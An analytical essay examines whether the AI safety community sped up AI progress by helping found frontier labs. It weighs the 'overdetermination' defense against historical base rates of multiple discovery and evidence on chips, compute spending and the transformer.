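# Overdetermination of deep learning progress as a defense against blame for accelerating AI

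## What is the charge of accelerating AI, and what is the overdetermination defense?

Some of the people most worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also helped to found, fund and staff the companies that now build it. Critics, including members of the same circle, accuse them of bringing the danger closer. The overdetermination defense is that AI would have advanced rapidly without them, because cheap graphics chips, the revenues of large technology companies, academic research and rivalry between states were enough to drive it.

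### Deep learning, frontier labs and the safety community

Nearly all leading AI systems today are built with deep learning, a method that uses neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple units. To train a network, developers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the strengths of the connections between units (the parameters) to reduce the error. Researchers had most of these ideas by the 1980s, but deep learning didn't start to displace rival methods until about 2012, when networks running on graphics chips designed for video games began to win image recognition contests.

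A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. Between 2018 and 2022, developers improved these models largely by using more compute (the amount of calculation used in training), more data and more parameters, an approach called scaling. They changed the design little. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought these improved models to the general public.

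A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Three matter most to this dispute: DeepMind (London, 2010, part of Google since 2014), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021). All three say they aim to build far more than chatbots. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's charter commits the company to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

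The safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers and funders who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, or rationalists, who discuss clear reasoning and the future of AI on the internet forum LessWrong. The community recruits deliberately. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% of respondents named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path.

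Some of those recruits went to work at the labs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* compares this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one happy community and go to the same parties, and notes that two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. The arrangement was not always stable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months. But it lasted long enough to raise the awkward question of how much the labs owed their progress to people who feared it.

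### The 2023 charge

The best-known answer came from inside the community. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened shared offices in Berkeley, California, in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks, and it estimated that 500 to 600 people had used them. In January 2023 it told users that it would close the offices. Its leader, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in quick messages on the office's internal chat, which they published that March as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka warned readers that he was not confident about the details, and Pace warned that he had drafted in a hurry.

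Habryka made the charge in reply to a user of the offices who had asked him to say more about the idea that the space might do net harm. He said that effective altruism, the rationality community and ideas about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world where none of the three existed, though he was "quite uncertain" about that. It also felt to him that the community had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group, and "timelines" refers to how soon AGI will arrive.

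Pace wrote the announcement of the closure and a separate message of his own. In the message, he listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that had drawn on the community's resources without, in his view, holding to values such as integrity and truth-seeking. This complaint is about the projects' character and doesn't address the speed of AI progress.

Habryka's few sentences combine a historical claim (the community helped to found the labs), a value judgement (a world without them might be better) and a claim about acceleration (AGI will come sooner as a result). The overdetermination defense disputes only the claim about acceleration. A defender can accept every detail of the founding stories and still hold that the labs hardly changed the date of AGI. One reader replied with roughly this argument under the post, saying that latecomers with cheaper chips would have caught up fast.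 In the message, Habryka gives no figure for "quite large" and doesn't describe what the world would have looked like without the labs.

Besides the founding of companies, Habryka pointed to research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he guessed had brought a surge of money into AI and potentially an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Safety researchers developed it partly to control models, but Habryka suspected that it also removed an obstacle to selling them. He also wrote that unless one could trust Anthropic's leaders, the community was only adding another competitor to the race.

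In an older message in the same post, from October 2022, Habryka went further, writing that talk of AGI risk had mostly made people more eager to race. He added that people concerned about the risk were responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI", which he took to suggest that their counterfactual impact was substantial. But doing a large share of the work does not show that others would not have done it. Habryka acknowledged that the community might just attract clever people who are open to strange ideas, though he thought this explanation less likely. If it is correct, some of those people might have worked on AI anyway.

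The charge was soon repeated without its original caveats. In April 2023 Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quoted the passage, credited it to Habryka and Pace jointly, and praised the influence that the passage had criticized. It called the community's influence "truly remarkable", offered congratulations, and described the people who warn of doom as in practice the greatest accelerationists. More recently, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentioned in passing, as a known fact, that writing about AI doom had inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Neither piece considers what would have happened otherwise, and repetition has made the charge familiar without adding evidence for it.

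### The defense in three premises

The defense usually turns up as a remark in the middle of some other argument. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Cheap graphics chips, the revenues of large technology companies, academic research and rivalry between states were together, or even separately, enough to produce rapid AI progress.
2. These causes did not depend on the safety community.
3. Whoever does not change an outcome is not to blame for it.

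It follows that the safety community is not to blame for rapid AI progress.

The strength of the defense depends on the words "together, or even separately." If the four causes were enough only in combination, then all four had to be in place without the community's help, and the defense fails if any one was missing or too weak. If each was enough alone, the defense holds even without the other three. The second reading is much more robust but much harder to believe, since neither a rich company nor an ambitious government could have done much with deep learning on the computers of 1990.

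Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but Habryka's guess about RLHF in effect denies that company money, one of the four causes, was independent. If safety researchers' work made chatbots fit to sell, and saleable chatbots led Microsoft and Google to spend heavily, then the community caused some of that spending. A defender cannot then claim that this part of the spending would have happened anyway.

Premise 3 is a moral claim that facts about chips or budgets cannot settle. It relies on the but-for test, under which something is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

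The defense takes its name from a word used by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that as it grew more important it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a LessWrong post, quotes this as an example of the dangerous argument that it matters little if safety researchers advance AI capabilities, since others will soon do similar work.

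The post's main objection is that useful ideas can go unused. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT the market put little pressure on them to find every improvement. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread and labs began to train models to do it. This is a single case, and a commenter questioned whether the gap had slowed progress as drastically as the post claims. It does show that even if someone else would have made an advance, they might have made it years later.

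A second objection is that a few hundred alignment researchers may not be replaceable as a group, even if each one is individually. According to the post, if each of them reasons that others would do the work anyway, their small accelerations add up. Christiano was writing about one technique and about the incidental effects of safety research, which he expected to be a small part of total progress. Defending the whole community requires considering how AI would have progressed without any of its members or the companies they helped to start.

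### Overdetermination and preemption

Strictly speaking, an outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to bring it about, so removing one would not have prevented it. For example, if two people share a bedroom and both their alarms ring at seven, either alarm alone would have been enough to wake them both.

In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the effect while another is only a backup. Suppose an alarm rings at seven, and the sleeper gets up and switches off a second alarm set for ten past. The first alarm clearly woke the sleeper. But if the but-for test is applied to whether the sleeper woke, rather than when, the first alarm does not count as a cause, because the second would have woken the sleeper anyway.

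Most of what people call overdetermination in AI is closer to preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF, but his point was that others would have developed it if they hadn't. Similarly, OpenAI released ChatGPT, but defenders argue that Google or some other company would have released something similar later. In AI debates, the word "overdetermined" covers both preemption and cases where several sufficient causes operate at once. The difference matters because a backup usually takes effect later and may not produce quite the same result, and the delay itself can have consequences.

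### Three strengths and three outcomes

Premise 1 is too vague to test because it refers only to "rapid AI progress". It might mean only that the capabilities would have come eventually, that they would have come at about the same date (say, within a year or two), or that they would have come at the same date and in the same form, with the same kinds of models and labs and the same race between them. People also apply the premise to three different events, which makes nine claims in all: the breakthrough of about 2012, the large language models of 2018 to 2022, and the race to AGI since then.

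| Outcome | Eventually | At about the same date | Same date and same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning breakthrough, about 2012 | Neural networks would have overtaken rival methods at some point | They would have done so by about 2014 | An academic team would have won an image contest in 2012 with a network on graphics chips |
| Large language models, 2018 to 2022 | Someone would have trained very large text models | Models as capable as ChatGPT would have existed by about 2024 | A small lab devoted to AGI would have scaled up general text models and released a chatbot in 2022 |
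| Race to AGI since then | Several companies would have competed to build AGI one day | They would have been competing by the mid-2020s | The same few labs, some with safety as their founding purpose, would have led the race |

Habryka's remark about timelines falls in the middle column, so evidence that AI would have arrived eventually does not answer it. His worry that Anthropic adds a competitor to the race falls in the right-hand column, and it would remain even if AI would have arrived on exactly the same dates without Anthropic.

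Suppose that capability, C, grows in proportion to its present level, so that dC/dt = kC for some constant k. If one group's discovery doubles C overnight, every later milestone arrives one doubling time sooner, no matter how far off it is. A commenter used this model to dispute the suggestion in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small early advances compound into a much earlier catastrophe. The commenter argued that, on an exponential path, an advance brings later events forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to take the same step. This holds only if k stays fixed. A discovery that also attracts new investors raises k, and the time gained then grows with each later milestone. Habryka's guess about investment would therefore matter a lot if it were true.

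Evidence for one cell of the table is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, and trained it on two gaming graphics cards. They did not need the safety community, so the top row looks secure even in its right-hand column. But a project that a university group could run on two gaming cards is weak evidence about who else would have paid for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took millions of dollars' worth of compute, and it was then far from obvious that a bigger model would repay the cost. To show that someone else would have built an equal model by about the same date, a defender has to identify who had the money and a reason to spend it that way.

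Defenders of the community often add that its members made the leading labs more careful than other companies would have been. If so, the community changed the form of the race, and the strongest version of premise 1 is false. A defender who wants to credit the community with this greater care has to rely on one of the weaker versions.

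## How often does someone else make the same invention?

Every version of premise 1 depends on substitutes. People working independently sometimes arrive at the same result, which sociologists call multiple discovery. Historical cases give rough base rates for how often substitutes appear.

### From lists to rates

Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, collected roughly 260 and argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries with only one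 known maker (singletons) are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton pointed out that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they know others are close behind. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if someone had not got there first.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. If that holds for AI, progress would hardly have been slower without the safety community.

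But a list of multiple discoveries doesn't show what share of all discoveries they make up. A hundred and fifty multiples would be half of all discoveries if there had been 300, and 0.1% if there had been 150,000. People who compile such lists also look for multiples and have no reason to record discoveries that only one person made. There is a bias in the other direction too, since researchers usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, and their unfinished work never gets onto a list.

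In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people must work on it before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If too few people work on it, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Merton was warning funders not to cut "wasteful duplication" out of science, but his reasoning applies equally to a field in which only a handful of groups are attempting something.

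### Scooped scientists, proteins and patents

Estimating how often ideas are duplicated requires taking a whole population of ideas and counting how many occurred to more than one person. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this. In one, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in spring 1966 and asked if anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being scooped over a whole project was about 2.5%.

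Hill and Stein found nearly the same rate with much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, they normally deposit their model in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The archive therefore records finished work by teams that were beaten to publication as well as by those that published first. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins.

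Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so when two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office held an interference proceeding to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with some 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and gets a rate of 0.02%, even counting every case as a true coincidence. This probably understates how many people had the same idea, since a rival who never files can't cause an interference.

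Clancy also looks for inventions that someone made again later. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners cited about 14% within the following decade as grounds for rejecting a newer application. Many of those applications only partly overlapped with the old patent, so he estimates the reinvention rate at no more than about 8% per decade. He doesn't put much weight on this figure, because it may include people who copied a patent and failed to disguise it, and it leaves out people who found the invention in the records and gave up.

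### Science divided by war

It is hard to observe what would have happened without a discovery, because the people best able to repeat it soon hear about it. Wars and political blocs have occasionally kept the news from them. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike with each year of the war. The two groups drifted towards different subjects rather than continuing to make the same discoveries in parallel, though a few years of separation is a short test.

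The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow, whose members developed subjects that American mathematicians worked on far less than one would expect given how many American mathematicians there were. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed for 20 years to solve a problem, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he took it to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

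These cases show that a large and capable community can miss an idea within its reach for decades. They don't show how often this happens with the most important ideas. Clancy notes that the number of mathematics papers and citations changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. He suggests that the most important results may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that mathematicians on both sides had found them.

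### How long a missed idea waits

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would stay unpublished if a researcher dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in any given year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For projects that take a year, the studies of papers suggest a p of 2 to 3%, which gives a 54% to 67% chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years. If the same risk of being scooped is spread over a two-year project, that chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

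The table applies the formula to other rates and periods.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the advance | Still missing after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 49% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

The 10% row is Clancy's guess at what the rate might be for an important idea, and no study measured it. At that rate, the idea turns up within 20 years in nearly nine cases out of ten, which is much of what the "eventually" version of premise 1 requires. But the rate gives very little support to the claim that AI would have arrived at about the same date, because the chance of a substitute within two years is only 19%. For that chance to reach 50%, the yearly rate would have to be about 29%, more than ten times the rate at which scientists ordinarily get scooped.

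The calculation assumes that p is constant over time. It might rise as related knowledge grows and the idea becomes more obvious, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. For an advance that depends on computing power, a rising p seems more likely, because an experiment that only a rich company can afford today may be within a university's budget in ten years. In that case, assuming a constant p overstates the wait. The calculation also assumes that every idea has the same chance of being found, which is clearly wrong.

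### Ideas that look important in advance

More researchers work on a problem when they expect it to matter. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations the structure of each protein would attract, using only facts available before anyone began work on it, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers had already discussed it. Many more teams worked on the proteins with high predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins whose structures were solved by more than one team also received more citations per paper, with 26 over five years compared with 17 for proteins solved by only one team.

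The other data sets also suggest that important ideas are duplicated more often. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to report having been scooped, and valuable patents were more often grounds for rejecting a later application. These data don't give a yearly rate for the most important ideas, but they explain how the lists of famous coincidences can be so long when coincidence is rare overall. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose main trunk is robust while the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

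Hill and Stein's prediction used only what scientists could have known beforehand. This matters because an idea attracts many researchers if people can see that it will be important. If its importance becomes clear only afterwards, it may have had no more people looking for it than the idea in an average paper, and if they had given up, it could have taken a very long time for anyone else to find it. Clancy considers such ideas the real weak point in scientific progress.

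### Potter's count of major inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) starts with inventions now recognized as important. Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for independent rivals to each. He found multiple effort for 105 of them (55%), meaning that a second person had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build it, or succeeded. For 72 (38%), there were several successes or near-successes. The shares varied little between kinds of invention, and the overall rate of multiple effort changed little over the period.

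This is far above the 2 to 3% for ordinary science, and Potter suspects that importance accounts for part of the gap. Part must also come from what he counted as a multiple. The physicist Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like the transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs sought to patent a working one. His device almost certainly could not have been built with the materials of the 1920s, but it still counts as a multiple. More than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. A long run of attempts like this suggests that someone would eventually have succeeded, but not that a replacement would have arrived within a year or two of any particular date.

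But even this generous count leaves 85 major inventions for which Potter found no independent rival of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with Lemley's "almost all". Some of these inventions may have had rivals who left no record, since people rarely write about failed attempts.

Potter excluded efforts that copied somebody else's. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently started by working backwards from a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Without that sample, he might not have tried. Similarly, when a company trained a large language model after seeing GPT-3, we learned that others could copy OpenAI's result, but little about whether they would have tried without it.

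Clancy worries about ideas whose importance only becomes clear later. Potter's sample includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and its rate of multiples is still high. Potter calls this weak evidence, because he did not sort the inventions by how promising they had looked at the time and compare the more promising ones with the less promising ones. That comparison would be the most useful for judging the overdetermination defense, but he expects the sorting to be very difficult.

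### Counting the ideas that nobody finds

Every study so far begins with ideas that somebody found. To estimate how many were missed altogether, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested treating discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose there are a thousand ideas waiting and a thousand researchers, each of whom hits on one at random. Some ideas will get several discoverers and others none. If the mean number of discoverers per idea is m, the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers follows the Poisson distribution:

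P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

With m = 1, there are as many discoveries as ideas, but about 368 of the thousand ideas have no discoverer, 368 have one, 184 have two and 80 have three or more.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this against the historical lists. According to Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He later analysed 579 multiples and found that chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius. He estimated that over one third of ideas are never found. A process with such a high failure rate would produce the same long list of multiples, so the list does not prove Merton's inference that discoveries are inevitable.

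Neither Simonton nor Potter applies the model to Potter's inventions, but they can be used to illustrate it. Potter's sample contains only ideas that somebody found, and the model puts the share of those with two or more discoverers at 1 − m/(eᵐ − 1). If that share is 38%, m is about 0.9 and 41% of comparable ideas would have been missed. With the looser figure of 55%, m is about 1.4 and 24% would have been missed.

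The model also quantifies the objection that a group may be irreplaceable even if each member is replaceable. The mean m is the number of people searching multiplied by each one's chance of success. If m is 1, removing a community that makes up half the searchers would lower m to 0.5 and raise the share of missed ideas from 37% to 61%. Removing one person out of a thousand would barely change either figure.

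These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Rivals stop once a result is published, so many multiples never happen and the true m is higher than the fitted one. Simonton also thought the lists might greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. The model gives every idea the same m, although the protein data show enormous differences in how many teams pursue each one. It also contains no dates, so an idea that somebody would have found five years later can count as missed. The most serious problem appears in Simonton's computer simulations. Some versions let researchers communicate or made some ideas easier to find than others. All versions produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of ideas nobody found varied between them. The share of missed ideas therefore can't be determined from the historical record, and 37% is best read as a reason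 not to assume that it is zero.

### Contingency in the history of technology

Historians and philosophers discuss this issue under the name of contingency. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun, the outcome would be radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks the same question about technology and argues that a society's starting point strongly influences what it invents, but within limits. People can combine existing technologies in far more ways than they will ever try, and technologies that get an early lead, often by accident, attract the money and talent that keep them ahead. But nature has the same regularities for everyone, inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't, and perhaps only a small share of the possible combinations is useful. Clancy concludes that people can greatly change the timing, order and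 details of technologies, but that the major paradigms probably turn up in some form anyway.

That is close to accepting the "eventually" column for deep learning and doubting the other two. It is a judgement based on many lines of research, and nobody can test it directly.

The philosopher John Beatty has pointed out that Gould's thought experiment mixes two kinds of contingency. An outcome may be contingent because the same starting point could have led somewhere else by chance, or because it depended on a particular earlier event. The charge against the safety community is of the second kind, that AI would have come later without these people. Evidence that AI's history was full of luck doesn't establish this, because a replay might have been slower with the same people or faster without them.

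### Which rate applies to AI?

Deep learning has multiple discoveries of its own, but they don't settle how scaling looked before it had worked, and the base rates are most useful for that question. Anybody could think of training a bigger network, but fewer people believed that the gains would justify the cost. If many well-funded groups believed this before GPT-3, scaling was like one of the popular proteins, and a yearly chance of 10%, 30% or more is reasonable. If only a few people did, scaling was an idea whose importance became obvious afterwards, and the 2 to 3% for ordinary research is the better starting point.

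Even then, the comparison is imperfect because most of these base rates describe results that a small team could reach with modest resources. Large language models are expensive, so fewer groups could have built one in another's place, but those groups are easier to identify. Their research papers, hardware purchases and internal plans from before GPT-3 are better evidence of what they would have done than any average over 190 inventions.

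## Would cheaper chips and academic research have produced deep learning anyway?

Researchers publish their scores and usually describe their hardware, so it is fairly clear who else was close to a given result. In image recognition, a Swiss laboratory was winning contests with deep networks trained on gaming chips before the Toronto team published AlexNet. Several groups had the main ideas behind large language models early, but cheaper chips account for only a small part of the later growth in computing power used for training.

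### Why gaming chips suit neural networks

Each unit in a layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. For unit j, the sum is w₁ⱼx₁ + … + wₙⱼxₙ, where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input i to unit j. The unit then passes this sum through a simple function. The sums within a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small processors can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast cores and computes most of them one after another.

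Video games need similar arithmetic. To draw one frame, a computer must work out the colour of a million or more pixels, and it can do most of these calculations separately. Gamers bought graphics chips (GPUs) for this, and their money paid for better ones long before AI researchers were a market worth designing for. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker, released CUDA, a tool that gave programmers control of the chips' low-level instructions so they could use them for more than graphics. Brian, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers CUDA crucial for machine learning, and dates Nvidia's library of ready-made routines for neural networks to 2014, two years after AlexNet.

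In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated that an ordinary computer of 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one of 1991. Careful GPU code added another factor of 50 to 100, for a combined speedup of three to six million times. Their network for reading handwritten Chinese characters took a few days to train on GPUs and would have taken more than a year without them.

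### AlexNet's rivals

Cireşan and Meier worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. In January 2011, they and their colleagues described convolutional networks running on GPUs in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. These networks, which slide the same small filter across the whole image, had the best published scores on several standard tests, and the group improved on them over the following year.

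| Date | Test | IDSIA's error rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 19.51% | Best published result at the time |
| 2011 | Traffic signs, contest in San Jose | 0.56% | Humans: 1.19% |
| February 2012 | CIFAR-10 | 11.21% | Previous best: 18.50% |
| February 2012 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.23% | Humans: about 0.2% |

The traffic sign figures come from Schmidhuber's own survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), and he has an obvious interest in showing that his group came first. But the figures are results from a public contest. The runner-up among the neural networks, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, made three times as many errors as the Swiss network, and the best non-neural method made six times as many. The survey also traces neural networks on GPUs back to other teams' work in 2004 and 2009. His *My First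 Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) adds two contests that the group won in 2012, on finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue and on tracing neurons.

Later in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million high-resolution photographs in 1,000 classes. On the test set from the 2010 contest, the right label was missing from its top five guesses 17.0% of the time, considerably better than any earlier method. The Swiss group had not published anything on photographs of this size and variety, but it had trained a network on about 940,000 small grey images of Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, so it could already handle about a million examples and thousands of classes.

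The two teams were less than two years apart and not isolated from each other. Both built on an older line of convolutional networks, and Krizhevsky had helped to assemble CIFAR-10, one of the Swiss group's main tests. These links would matter a lot to whether Toronto would have succeeded without Lugano, but they matter much less to what would have happened without AlexNet, because the Swiss results came first and can't have depended on it.

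Speech recognition changed over the same few years. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported that groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all beaten the established method with deep networks. These results weren't independent discoveries, because the groups wrote the article together and shared a training procedure, which first trains the network one layer at a time on unlabeled speech, then trains all the layers together to predict the correct speech sounds. Hinton also co-wrote the AlexNet paper. The results are better evidence of demand, since by the time AlexNet appeared, three large companies had tried deep learning on a commercial problem and found that it worked.

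Cireşan and his colleagues skipped the layer-by-layer stage and found that the standard training method of the 1980s was sufficient, given enough labelled examples and fast enough chips. Two different methods therefore began to work at about the same time, which suggests a common cause, and hardware is the obvious candidate. Hinton and colleagues wrote that two decades earlier neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms had been good enough for networks with many layers.

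Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning benefited in this way. If Hooker is right, the rise of neural networks was partly an accident of gamers' demand for graphics chips, and a world with different chips might have favoured another method. This weakens the claim that technology follows one fixed path, but it gives no reason to blame the safety community, which had no influence on the video game market.

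The overdetermination defense succeeds for the breakthrough of about 2012. Without AlexNet, the Swiss group, LeCun's group or one of the speech teams would very probably have shown by 2014 that deep networks beat their rivals, and some of them already had. Companies might have taken a year or two longer to notice without such a dramatic result on photographs. Cheap chips and academic research were enough together, though neither would have been alone.

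### How much of the growth came from cheaper chips?

After 2012, the leading experiments came to need far more computing power than two gaming cards could supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

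Chips improved much more slowly. According to Epoch AI, their performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is also roughly 49% a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) uses an older Epoch figure of around 30% a year.

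The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. For training compute to grow fivefold a year while compute per dollar grows by 49%, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold. Because spending and compute per dollar multiply, their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where cheaper chips explain about 25% of the growth (log 1.49 ÷ log 5). If compute per dollar grows by 30% a year instead, they explain 16%.

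If budgets had stayed flat, a tenfold increase in training compute would have taken between six and nine years, and the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would have taken between 23 and 35 years. Cheap chips made large language models possible, but the timing of their arrival also depended on decisions to spend several times more every year.

After 2022 the supply of chips was no longer independent of the labs either. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Spending on the chips in its price study rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the last. Gamers had paid for the chips of 2012, but OpenAI's products helped create the demand for the newer chips, so the newer chips aren't the independent cause that premise 2 requires.

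### The transformer and its alternatives

Modern language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so a chip has to finish each word before starting the next. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which is the kind of work GPUs do well.

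An independent equivalent is harder to find for the transformer than for AlexNet. The realistic alternative in 2017 was to continue with LSTMs, which were two decades old. But other groups could have afforded to develop the transformer. According to Peter Barnett, the Google team trained all its models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a good university department could have done that work.

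These figures leave out failed experiments, preliminary work and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. Barnett's count also gives every innovation the same weight, though some mattered far more than others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which ones mattered in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined effect was less than a factor of ten.

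They then compared transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gap. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the total efficiency gain that they could account for (about 3,360-fold).

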